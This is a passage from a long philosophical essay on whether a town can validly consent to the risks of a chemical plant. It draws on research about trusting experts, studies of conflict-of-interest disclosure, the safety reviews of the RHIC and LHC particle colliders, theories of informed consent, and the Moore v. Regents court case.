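Levy thinks that philosophers have asked too much of such checks. He argues that a layperson can't know whether agreement among experts means anything without knowing whether the experts depend too much on one another. But all scientists depend on others. A biologist, for example, rightly accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. How much dependence is healthy varies from field to field, and only someone who knows the field can tell when there is too much.

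Levy makes the same point about interests. Climate sceptics take money from people who want to sell oil, but climate scientists also need grants and want prestige. Levy doesn't think these interests are equally corrupting, but he thinks a person who seriously wonders whom to believe couldn't work out the difference without understanding a good deal about how science works. Track records can be just as hard to judge. Experts still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered the number of deaths, even though deaths are among the easiest things to measure.

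Experts engage in what philosophers call "epistemic trespassing" when they pass judgement on questions outside their own field, and such judgements are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a layperson who decides which of two epidemiologists to believe is doing something similar, with even less training. Discovering that you formed a belief this way undermines your justification for holding it.

He accepts that people use these checks and can gain knowledge from them. But in his view, the checks only extend trust that people already have. Two people may both check credentials conscientiously, but the one who trusts universities will believe a professor, while the one who trusts a different institution will believe its experts.

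*Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (Simpson and Handfield, 2025) raises a difficulty for an earlier book by Levy. If people mostly have to defer, there must still be some way to tell good deference from bad. For example, colonial explorers who ignored what indigenous people told them about diet were also deferring, but only to their own side. Levy replies in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* (2025) that Simpson and Handfield have badly mischaracterised his view.

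Grundmann's rule is simpler. Laypeople can accept what most scientists agree on, unless they learn that the system for choosing scientists has broken down, as it did when the Soviet Union imposed Lysenko's biology. He argues that they can know roughly how that system works, through training, open competition and rewards for criticism, and so can treat scientists as at least minimally competent. Levy could fairly say that following this rule means extending trust to science. The rule is also little use to the town, because a chemical firm doesn't hire and promote people in that way.

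I think the town's best reply to Levy is implicit in Grundmann's distinction between negative and positive signs.

A layperson can notice that nobody outside the firm has seen the test results without knowing any chemistry, but would need to know a great deal to show that the results are sound. Levy's examples are long public disputes in which both sides have professors, funding and ready answers, so the warning signs seem to appear on both sides. The town's case is simpler. Its people can competently conclude that they have no good reason to believe the firm, but not that the firm is wrong.

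That reply justifies doubt but doesn't supply grounds for belief. Levy's own remedy is more likely to provide them. When buyers stopped knowing sellers personally, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and laws to replace personal reputation. Levy wants similar arrangements for information, so that sources showing the signs of trustworthiness people already look for are actually reliable.

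### Whether it helps to disclose a conflict of interest

Professional rules often require advisers to reveal their interests, on the theory that listeners will then discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this theory with jars of coins. According to *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, the study involved 146 students and six jars holding between $10.01 and $27.06. "Estimators" saw a jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer they came to its value. "Advisers" got a better look and suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers gained from a high guess learned of that incentive.

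| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators became more sceptical, but they discounted the suggestions by only $2.67 more than before. Advisers therefore earned more with disclosure, and estimators earned less.

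*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that a warning entitles them to mislead, and in a follow-up study people did judge biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. An experiment with house prices gave much the same result as the one with coin jars. In another study, however, some advisers became more restrained after disclosure, and Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* quotes Cain and his co-authors cautioning that disclosure need not always do harm.

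In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. Participants chose between two lotteries decided by rolling a die. Lottery A was worth more than twice as much as lottery B on average, but some advisers would get a prize of their own only if the participant chose B. Among participants whose conflicted adviser recommended B, 52% took the advice when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% took it when the adviser had disclosed it. Participants trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they felt pressure to comply because refusing now looked like an accusation and they didn't want to seem unwilling to help. Sah and her colleagues call this pressure a burden on the people whom disclosure should protect.

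Participants felt less pressure when they learned of the conflict of interest from someone else, chose in private or had time to think. A town that hears the firm's case at a public meeting would therefore do better to vote by secret ballot a few weeks later than by a show of hands in front of the chairman.

The prospect of disclosure can also lead advisers to avoid conflicts of interest. Medical Xpress (2014) describes experiments in which advisers could choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid one, and the same happened in a study with 248 participants when disclosure was voluntary.

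For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, the National Institutes of Health (the main public funder of American medical research) or no funder. The doctors recognised good methods, but they rated a trial as less rigorous when a company had paid for it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. The odds ratio for willingness to prescribe, comparing company-funded with publicly funded trials, was 0.52, where 1 would mean no difference. The effect of company funding was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

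Disclosing industry funding had little apparent effect on other doctors. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosure made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they considered a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Psychiatrists who received visits from drug representatives or money from drug companies found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, also found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

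Some of these differences are easy to explain. The advisers with the coin jars could exaggerate in response to disclosure, whereas the doctors read the same summaries with or without it. The doctors also didn't have to disappoint anyone in person. Kesselheim's doctors each saw several trials, which may have made the funder more noticeable, and Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted conflicted advice better when they could compare it with clearly unbiased advice. The experiments also measured different things. The coin-jar and house-price studies could test whether people corrected for bias by the right amount, because the researchers knew the true values. The studies of doctors could show that they lost confidence in a trial, but nobody could say exactly how far they should have discounted trials of invented drugs.

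Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, add that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The townspeople won't get such a clear signal. They already know that the firm owns the plant, so a formal disclosure would tell them little, but they don't know how much the firm's interest has changed its figures.

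### Physicists judging their own colliders

A real group of experts has been in almost the same position as the firm's engineers, but with the whole world in place of the town. In 1999, newspapers reported fears that a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, might destroy the Earth. The machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), would smash gold nuclei together. People worried that this could create a black hole, make empty space unstable, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of the same.

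Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to investigate. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment that would use the machine. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000), by Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek, firmly ruled out a catastrophe. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, raised similar fears. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice, Mangano and colleagues, also found no danger. Four of its five authors worked at CERN.

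Both reports relied heavily on evidence from cosmic rays, particles from space that constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with more energy than any collider can produce. By the CERN report's calculation, cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already amounted to about a hundred thousand LHC programmes, and the Earth has survived them.

This argument has a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates will usually pass straight through the Earth, while something created in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. In a 2008 paper on hypothetical stable black holes, Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. If such black holes could consume a planet quickly, these stars should have vanished long ago, but astronomers can see many very old ones.

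A layperson can use Goldman's five sources to assess the physicists. Their arguments are mostly esoteric, but outsiders can check an important premise, that the Moon and old stars are still there. They also responded to criticism by publishing more detailed arguments, as Anderson would want. Their credentials were superb, and Wilczek later won a Nobel Prize. Other physicists agreed with them, including a panel set up by CERN's scientific policy committee, but particle physicists in general had a plain interest in seeing the machines run.

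The physicists had an excellent track record on particles, but they had no record of predicting whether an experiment would destroy the world. RHIC and the LHC have since run for years without a disaster, but no one would have been left to observe one that destroyed the Earth. The same problem affects arguments from the Earth's survival. It doesn't affect the argument from white dwarfs in the same way, because people would still be here to notice if distant ones had disappeared.

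The physicist Adrian Kent criticised the RHIC assessments in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). Dar, De Rújula and Heinz had argued from astronomical evidence in 1999 that the chance of a strangelet catastrophe was below 2 in 100 million, and had treated this as reassuring. Kent multiplied that limit by a world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from Busza and his colleagues gave 60,000. Kent argued that to match existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about one in a thousand million million per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. He acknowledged that Busza and his colleagues also had theoretical reasons for ruling out a disaster, but he objected to the level of risk that people were willing to call acceptable, which is not a question of physics.

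Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When a report says that the chance of disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full chance is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand of disaster. That possibility alone adds a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a thousand times the figure in the report. Experts do make such mistakes. The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954, assumed that one form of lithium in it would add almost nothing to the explosion. It added a great deal, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted.

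Physicists have a strong reply. The formula doesn't give the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand may be far too high. If a proof that a new kind of bread is harmless contained a mistake, the bread would still be very unlikely to end the world. The reasoning behind the formula would also apply to almost anything new, since no safety argument is certain.

The physicists can add that their case rests on four arguments. According to standard theory, the LHC doesn't have enough energy to make black holes. If it made them anyway, they should evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, most would grow too slowly to matter. If they grew quickly, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the white dwarfs we observe. The Earth would be in danger only if all four arguments were wrong. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance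 that all four failed would be one in a hundred million, and even that would only make a disaster possible. The cosmic-ray evidence also hardly depends on which theory of black holes is true. The physicists and their children would face the same danger as everyone else. The papers are public, and any physicist who found a fatal flaw in them would become famous.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg praised the thoroughness of the safety arguments and denied only that the arguments were infallible. They never claimed that the LHC was probably dangerous, which is the view the reply refutes. The same community of physicists produced and checked all four arguments, so the arguments are not fully independent, but they would have to share a very large mistake to leave much risk.

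The physicists' willingness to stand next to the machine is good evidence that they didn't think the risk was one in ten, but it is almost no evidence of whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion. Many people accept a one-in-a-million chance of death to drive a few hundred miles, and a physicist might well accept it for the experiment of a lifetime. For the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, the same chance comes to 6,700 expected deaths.

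A layperson had more reason to believe the physicists than the town has to believe the firm, mainly because much of the physicists' evidence was astronomical, and people with no stake in colliders could examine it. But the laboratories chose the reviewers. In *Might a Laboratory Experiment Destroy Planet Earth?* (2000), the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed having one team of experts argue that an experiment was dangerous and another argue that it was safe. That would have given the public something closer to Goldman's two rival experts.

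## What a person must be told and must understand to give valid consent

The town has, at best, weak grounds for believing what the firm says about explosions. Whether that makes its consent invalid depends on how much people must know before they can agree to a risk. In medicine they often know little. In a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, 29% wrongly agreed that their trial's treatment had already been proved the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Nearly two-thirds did not recognise that joining a trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich (2021) cite these figures in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?* and ask whether such patients gave valid consent. If they didn't, much medical research wrongs the people who take part in it.

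The usual conditions for valid consent include both disclosure and understanding. The main codes of research ethics require researchers to explain whatever participants must understand. But either can occur without the other. A heart surgeon who needs a heart operation understands the risks before anyone explains them, and a frightened patient can listen to a full explanation and take in none of it.

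### Consent as authorisation and as communication

In their 1986 book, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat consent as a way of autonomously authorising something. As Tom Dougherty explains in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), they think this requires understanding the action's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. The understanding can come from any source, so the heart surgeon doesn't need an explanation. Faden and Beauchamp also require at least a justified belief about these things. Their view therefore supports step 4 in the argument against the town's consent, which says that consent to a serious risk is valid only if the person has a justified grasp of the risk's existence and rough size.

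The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for basing consent on autonomy. A patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is not an autonomous choice, but surgeons still may not operate on him by force. So people's control over their own bodies can't depend entirely on what they understand. This example is about refusal, though, which may require less knowledge than consent, since the town could turn down the plant on a hunch.

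Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill see consent as a way of permitting particular acts that would otherwise be wrong, such as cutting someone open. They deny that it is mainly about autonomy, and they think it depends on successful communication. A surgeon who recites the risks to a patient who follows none of them has not communicated them. So the cancer patients' mistakes are serious on this view too.

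Manson and O'Neill see a second use for disclosure. A patient who understands little of what a doctor says may still reasonably infer that the doctor isn't trying to hide anything. That inference is risky for the town, because a firm that publishes one clean test out of five looks just as open as one that ran a single test and published it.

### Much to disclose, little to understand

Gopal Sreenivasan thinks that participants in a trial need only understand what it means to consent and, roughly, what will happen to them, for example that they will get injections. Researchers must still take reasonable steps to explain the rest. If reliable outsiders have judged that a trial's likely benefits to participants outweigh its risks, he sees no reason to treat an ignorant decision to join differently from an ignorant decision to stay out. Even if he is right about trials, his argument doesn't cover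 the town's plant, because nobody independent has assessed the plant.

Millum and Bromwich reach a similar conclusion without relying on outside assessors. They imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In the first case, the researcher knows only about A and B. She explains both and adds that there may be others. In the second case, she also knows about C but tells the patient exactly the same things. The patient understands just as much in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the researcher's conduct makes the consent invalid in the second case, because by withholding C she takes control of a decision that belongs to the patient.

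They derive a test for disclosure from this. A researcher must disclose a fact if

- she knows it,
- she has reason to think it is relevant to the person's decision, and
- she judges that the person would reasonably expect to hear it.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Millum and Bromwich, 2018) gives an example of a fact that fails this test. A patient with an extreme horror of beards consents to join a study, but would have refused if he had known that the chief investigator had one. His doctor had no reason to suspect this, so his consent is valid.

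The patient has to understand much less than the researcher has to disclose. He must know that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is permitting. You can lend someone your car without knowing why they want it, but you can't consent to a doctor "drawing" your blood if you think she wants to sketch it. In another example, Miguel has advanced lung cancer and agrees to take an experimental vaccine after his oncologist carefully explains the risks. A week later, when she asks whether the risks worry him, he says he is sure the vaccine is safe because she is a doctor. These three requirements don't rule out Miguel's consent.

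Millum and Bromwich think that researchers should help people decide well, and that this duty is stricter when more is at stake. It can therefore be wrong to enrol someone in a dangerous trial even if their consent is valid.

If they are right, step 4 is false, and the town could validly consent with no idea how likely an explosion was, as long as the firm had told it everything it should have. But their pair of cases shows only that disclosure matters for a reason other than understanding. It doesn't show that understanding a risk never matters, because the patient in both cases knows about two risks and knows that there may be more.

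### A duty to help people decide

Dougherty's theory takes something from both sides. He starts with a non-medical case called Hazardous Waste, which he adapts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Officials dig up dangerous waste to move it, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site gets hurt. Whether the pedestrian is responsible depends partly on what he was thinking, but also on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took sensible precautions and warned people. If they gave no warning, they can't defend themselves by saying that he chose to walk there.

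This leads Dougherty to what he calls the Facilitative Duty Principle. If X has a duty to help Y make a decision, and Y chooses as he does because X has breached that duty, X can't use Y's choice to justify interfering with Y's body, property or anything else Y has authority over.

In the case Uninformed, which Dougherty bases loosely on a Minnesota lawsuit from the 1950s, a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. The physician can't defend the operation by citing the signature, because the patient signed only as a result of the physician's silence. If the patient would have agreed anyway, the principle does not make his consent invalid. He can complain instead that the physician was negligent in taking the chance that the information mattered to him.

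Dougherty holds that the duty covers only information that the party seeking consent can reasonably be expected to be aware of. In his example, a researcher in 1900 gives a patient a radium enema after explaining all the risks the researcher knows about, but nobody has yet discovered that the radioactivity is dangerous. In 2000, another researcher gives the same treatment, knows about the danger and doesn't mention it. Only the second patient can complain that the researcher's failure to disclose invalidated his consent.

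The party seeking consent only has to take reasonable steps to explain. For a low-risk psychology study, an information sheet may be enough, even though researchers know that some participants won't read it carefully. If a participant says she doesn't understand the sheet, the researcher may have to talk her through it.

Two further principles cover people who remain ignorant after a proper disclosure. Under the Voluntary Ignorance Principle, consent can still be valid if the person chose not to learn the information offered. A pedestrian who reads only the word "Warning" on a long sign before crossing the site can't blame the officials for not knowing the rest. Under the Assumed Risk Principle, consent can still be valid if the person tried to understand, failed, and accepted the risk of going ahead. Dougherty says only that these principles hold for *some* facts.

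One objection to the second principle is that people normally take on a risk by knowing what it is, as boxers know about brain damage. A novice diver who doesn't know that water pressure increases with depth can hardly accept the dangers of pressure. Dougherty replies that people can know there is a risk without understanding its nature. A doctor who can't get a patient to understand an operation's side effects can still tell him that they are likely but minor. He then knows that the risk exists and roughly how big it is, and Dougherty thinks this could be enough for the patient to take responsibility for not knowing more.

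### Too ignorant to consent

Sometimes nobody is at fault and the person still knows too little. In Dougherty's case No Shared Language, mortar fire has trapped a refugee in a damaged shelter. A medic has three options:

- pull the refugee out now, with a 50% risk of paralysis
- wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee
- prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot

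The medic and the refugee share no language. Using gestures, the medic can convey only the idea of moving the refugee, who gives a thumbs-up.

The medic has done everything anyone could ask, so he or she has not breached the Facilitative Duty Principle. But the refugee knows nothing about the paralysis or the alternatives, and Dougherty concludes that the thumbs-up is not valid consent. The medic must instead do whatever is in the refugee's best interests, as if the refugee were unconscious. Dougherty thinks people need to know less to refuse than to consent, so a thumbs-down might still have had some moral force.

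He explains the case with an Absolute Position Principle. If X knows that Y made a choice because Y was not in a good enough position to make it, X can't use that choice to justify interfering with Y. The principle also explains why a signature is worthless if a third party holds a gun to the patient's head, even when the surgeon can do nothing about the gun.

Dougherty bases the standard for a good enough position on consent's two purposes, which are to protect people from one another and to let them relax that protection when they want to deal with one another. The standard must be high enough to protect people without making them miss out on valuable dealings. Stephen Kershnar (2021), in *The Context-Objection to a Sufficiently Favorable Position*, doubts that anything can justify requiring a particular amount of information. Calling the amount reasonable only raises the question of what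 makes it reasonable, and choosing the amount with the best results would make a right depend on future consequences. Dougherty's balancing looks like Kershnar's second option, which will trouble only people who think that rights can't depend on consequences. But it doesn't produce a precise standard, and Dougherty admits that the details will differ from one kind of consent to another.

He says the refugee could take responsibility for not knowing the nature of the risks, but not for being unaware that they exist, of their rough size, or that there are alternatives. This limits the two principles about ignorance. People may skip the details, or fail to follow them, and still consent, but they must know these three things.

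Dougherty is less sure than everyone else that people must have a basic idea of what they are agreeing to, because someone can apparently consent to a surprise. But if the surprise is a punch, the victim can fairly say that this wasn't what he had in mind, which suggests that he did have some idea of what he was agreeing to. The town doesn't need to settle this, because its residents know that they are approving a chemical plant.

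The limit means that the town's residents can give valid consent while ignoring the valves and pipes, but not while ignoring the chance of an explosion. If they read none of the firm's documents and have no idea whether the yearly chance is one in a hundred or one in a million, their consent is invalid, even though their ignorance is their own fault. That follows from Dougherty's limit, though he discusses no case quite like it. The firm also can't appeal to the town's best interests as the medic can, because the town can usually wait for an inspector, while the refugee may die if the medic waits.

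This brings Dougherty close to step 4, but he doesn't say what would justify a belief about the size of a risk, or whether a belief held purely on trust would be enough.

### Half-truths, honest mistakes and missing tests

Dougherty's principles and those of Millum and Bromwich have consequences for a firm that controls all the information and wants a particular answer, although these writers were not discussing chemical firms.

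Suppose the firm runs five tests and publishes only the one clean result. Millum and Bromwich say that people can deceive by omission. In their example, a researcher doesn't mention that a lumbar puncture can cause a headache, although up to a third of patients get one. Most people would take the silence to mean that there was no such risk. A researcher who hides a risk, even to spare someone worry, invalidates that person's consent if knowing the risk would have changed the decision. The firm knows about its other four tests, has good reason to think they matter, and must realise that the town would expect to hear of them, so by Millum and Bromwich's criteria it has to disclose them.

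Dougherty's first principle seems to lead to the same conclusion, since a duty to help people decide must include a duty not to mislead them. If the town approved the plant because of the selected result, the firm can't rely on the approval. If the town would have approved it anyway, the omission alone doesn't invalidate its consent, though the residents may still have been badly wrong about the size of the risk.

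Sincere bias is harder to deal with. Suppose the engineers want the plant to go ahead and honestly estimate the yearly chance of a deadly accident at one in a million, when it is really one in a thousand. On Millum and Bromwich's view, the engineers have withheld nothing they know, so they haven't taken control of the town's decision. On Dougherty's wording, it matters whether the firm could reasonably be expected to know better. It probably could if a competent engineer with no stake would have found the mistake in the same data, because wishful thinking is a familiar source of error and the firm could have asked an outsider to check the figures. This extends Dougherty's view, since his examples are a radium researcher who knows about the danger and another who could not have known, and neither is biased.

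If nobody could have found the mistake, the firm has done nothing wrong, but the town is still wrong about the risk by a factor of a thousand. Dougherty's paper supports two answers on whether the town's consent is valid. His Absolute Position Principle applies only if X *knows* that Y is badly placed. The firm doesn't know this, so on that wording it can rely on the town's consent. In his conclusion, however, he says that people validly consent only if they understand the risks, without mentioning what the other party knows. On that wording, the town never gave valid consent.

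The second wording also seems to make the consent of the patient in 1900 invalid, along with that of many people who try new drugs. Millum and Bromwich object to demanding theories because, if unknown risks made consent invalid, nobody could consent to an experiment. Dougherty's idea that people can accept risks they can't describe may answer this objection. A patient who hears that a new drug may have serious undiscovered effects knows something about the size of the risk, namely that it is uncertain and could be large. Similarly, the firm could say that its best estimate is one in a million but that no outsider has checked its method, which might be badly wrong. The town would then be in a better position to consent than if it had heard only the number.

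A firm may also lack information because it never looked. Millum and Bromwich discuss a researcher who doesn't know about a serious drug risk that several leading journals have recently reported. They say she has failed in a professional duty to keep up with her field. But they think her patient's consent is still valid, because she can't control his decision by withholding something she doesn't know. Dougherty's wording suggests that the consent is invalid, since a researcher can reasonably be expected to read the journals. However, he doesn't give an example of careless ignorance.

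His wording seems to give the better answer when the ignorant party has a stake. Otherwise the town's consent could be valid if a firm suspected a hazard and chose not to test for it, but not if the firm ran the test and hid the result. Millum and Bromwich can partly answer this, because their standard for disclosure requires a firm to say that it decided against a test, which the firm knows and the town would want to know. But their standard does not cover a firm that carelessly never thought of the test.

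Dougherty doesn't say how much a firm must investigate, although he allows that the cost of disclosure might limit the duty. It seems reasonable to expect more of a company that designed the plant, will profit from it and is the only party able to test it than of a family doctor who passes on findings from the journals. It also seems reasonable to expect the company to run a cheap test for a hazard that could kill hundreds of people.

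### Whether the stake itself must be disclosed

The Supreme Court of California faced this question in *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). The case had not gone to trial, so the judges had to assume the patient's allegations were true.

In October 1976, John Moore went to the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, with hairy-cell leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, told him that he had reason to fear for his life and recommended removing his spleen. Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation, Golde and a researcher, Shirley Quan, arranged to take parts of the spleen for research unrelated to Moore's care, without telling him.

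Moore kept travelling from Seattle to Los Angeles until 1983 because Golde told him that his health required it. On these visits Golde took samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. By August 1979, Golde had developed some of Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely. The university patented it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 of its shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years. When Moore asked whether his blood and tissue had any commercial value, he was told that they had none.

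The court held that doctors who ask for consent must disclose any personal research or financial interest that is unrelated to the patient's health but could affect their medical judgement. A doctor who does not may have acted without informed consent. The court rejected Moore's separate claim that the defendants had in effect taken his property.

The court was concerned with the quality of the doctor's advice. Doctors are supposed to weigh a treatment's benefits and risks to the patient. A doctor who also wants the patient's cells may be tempted to order a procedure that is useful to science but does the patient little or no good. The judges thought a reasonable patient would want to know about this possibility. Golde argued that research on cells already outside the body couldn't harm Moore. The court agreed that this would be true if a doctor thought of the research only afterwards, but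 a doctor who already had such plans might let them influence the recommendation, "consciously or unconsciously". Moore didn't have to show that his operation was unnecessary, and it had improved his condition.

The judges recognised that learning of a doctor's interests might distract patients from their own health, but they thought patients should decide what mattered to them. They also accepted that an interest might affect a recommendation too little to need disclosing.

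In dissent, Justice Mosk agreed that doctors should disclose such interests but called the threat of a lawsuit largely a "paper tiger". Moore would have to prove that no reasonably prudent person in his position would have agreed to the operation after hearing about the research, and almost anyone with leukaemia and a grossly enlarged spleen would have. Justice Broussard replied that Moore could still succeed over the later visits if he would have refused some of those procedures. Dougherty's first principle supports a similar distinction, because under it Golde's silence invalidates only the consent that resulted from it. Moore's consent to the operation may therefore have been valid, but his consent to years of sampling probably was not.

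On Dougherty's account, consent can be valid even when someone has breached a duty to disclose an interest. In one of his cases, a politician breaks the rules by hiding a donation from a shady foundation, and a neighbour who would have shunned him had she known invites him to dinner. He has wronged the public, but he isn't trespassing in her house, because the rule exists to let the public know who funds politicians, not to help people decide whom to invite home. Dougherty thinks researchers may have to declare their funders and conflicts of interest for similar reasons of transparency. If so, participants can give valid consent without understanding the declaration.

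If a participant wants nothing to do with tobacco companies and a researcher hides the fact that one is paying for the study, Dougherty finds it plausible that her consent is invalid, because she needed that fact to make her own decision. He leaves open whether the researcher's duty to disclose depends on what this participant would want to know or on what a typical participant would.

The participant objects to helping a tobacco company, even if the study is perfectly safe. The concern in *Moore* was that an interest can make advice worse. People deciding whether to accept a risk also need to know about a stake that could distort the advice they get, so such a stake seems to fall under Dougherty's first principle, although he doesn't make this argument.

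The legal duty in *Moore* would not apply to the chemical firm. The Supreme Court of California based that duty on the special relationship between doctor and patient, and held that neither the university nor the companies had such a duty of their own towards Moore. But the reason for the duty applies at least as strongly to the firm, whose engineers are the town's only advisers.

Unlike Moore, the town already knows about the main stake. The firm will obviously profit from approval, so a failure to mention that can't explain why the town consented. But the town might have consented because it didn't know about a less obvious interest, such as a bonus for the chief engineer if the plant opens on time. Even when people are told about an interest, the coin-jar experiments suggest that they don't know how far to discount the advice. It would help the town more to learn what the interest may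 have affected, including who chose the tests, which tests the firm decided against, and whether a manager can overrule an engineer who reports a hazard. By the court's reasoning, those facts are material too, and residents could understand them without knowing any chemistry.

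## Whether trust can take the place of understanding

Dougherty requires people to know roughly how large a risk is before they can consent to it, but he doesn't say whether they can know this simply by trusting whoever tells them. The answer matters for much medical research, since many people join trials because they trust the staff.

### Patients who trust the clinic

In *Informeret samtykke i kliniske forsøg*, Wadmann (2013) describes such people. From May 2010 to March 2011 she followed a drug trial at four Danish hospital clinics. The patients had several chronic illnesses, including diabetes and heart disease. She sat in on check-ups, interviewed 28 people (seven of them patients) and surveyed the Danish participants, 56 of whom replied. Denmark has free health care and bans payment for taking part in trials, so the patients didn't join for money or for treatment they couldn't otherwise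 afford.

A quarter of those who replied were in at least their fourth trial, and Wadmann writes mainly about such veterans. When she asked one of them about the written information, he said he hadn't read much of it and was just glad to get in. Another said he had been "patient number 97 or something" at the ordinary outpatient clinic. At the research clinic, the staff asked about his family and had time to talk. Patients and staff exchanged Christmas cards, and one patient compared going there to being part of a family. These patients were choosing to stay with the clinic, and the particular trial hardly mattered to them. When Wadmann asked in the survey what could make patients say no to a medical trial, 11 of the 31 who answered said that nothing could, or that they couldn't think of anything.

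Several patients were sure that the staff would never let them join anything risky. But the trial was partly meant to find out whether the drug was safe, so the staff didn't know. The trial ended early because strokes, kidney problems and high potassium levels were more common in patients taking the drug. According to the staff, the patients typically didn't worry about their own health when they heard this, and several asked to join another trial.

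Wadmann talked at length with only a few patients, most of them very ill and some angry with their family doctors, so her study can't show how common such trust is. She also cites a Spanish survey of 140 people in 40 trials. Of those who remembered getting the written information, 26% had not read it. While 88% of participants knew they could leave the trial, only 42% knew the treatment could have side effects.

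People who decide based on trust may or may not realise how little they know. In *All you Need is Trust?*, a study of genetic research in Sri Lanka, some participants seem to have agreed knowing that they didn't fully understand the research, while others had mistaken ideas about how it would benefit them.

### Four things that consent protects

In *Is Consent Based on Trust Morally Inferior to Consent Based on Information?* (2017), Nana Kongsholm and Klemens Kappel defend consent based on trust. They identify four moral concerns behind the demand for consent: autonomy, voluntariness, non-manipulation and non-exploitation. They conclude that consent based on trust can serve each at least as well as consent based on information.

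Kongsholm and Kappel, in an argument about autonomy quoted in BioEdge's *Trust me, I'm a doctor*, point out that people often agree to things that affect their well-being because they trust whoever proposes them, and that nobody normally calls this imprudent or irresponsible. They also think it reasonable to expect such decisions to turn out well in general. They see no relevant difference in medical research, so they judge decisions based on trust the same way there. The expectation of good results is the weakest part of the argument when applied to the town. People who let a garage decide about their brakes have usually driven home safely, but the town has no such experience of firms that predict rare explosions.

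Voluntariness is an easier question, because information doesn't free a patient from a threat. Trust can make it harder to refuse, as when the Danish patients felt that they depended on the clinic. But information can also have this effect, as in the lottery experiments, where disclosing the adviser's conflict of interest made it harder to refuse.

People who trust an expert without checking can be manipulated, but so can people who read the evidence. The firm that published one clean test out of five manipulated everyone who read its report, including the most careful readers. Reading protects people who can spot what is wrong or missing, and the townspeople can't. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* offers a test that doesn't depend on their expertise. It argues that trust always comes with the condition that the trusted party's relevant actions and motives could be made transparent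 to the person who trusts. If the town would stop trusting the firm after reading its internal emails, the firm is probably manipulating the town.

Exploitation depends partly on how weak a person's position is, and someone can fully understand a terrible bargain and still have to take it. *Beyond "Good Governance"* (Kongsholm, 2017), a thesis based partly on interviews with researchers and biobank donors in rural Pakistan, criticises the usual view that exploitation is only about how harms and benefits are shared. That view overlooks the social and cultural circumstances that make people vulnerable. The town's dependence on one set of experts is arguably such a circumstance, and more leaflets from those experts wouldn't remove it.

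Kongsholm and Kappel have a reasonable case on all four counts, but only for trust "under appropriate conditions". BioEdge reports that they accept trust only where the person or institution has been shown to be trustworthy. The town's trust doesn't currently meet that condition, because everything the town has been shown about the firm came from the firm itself.

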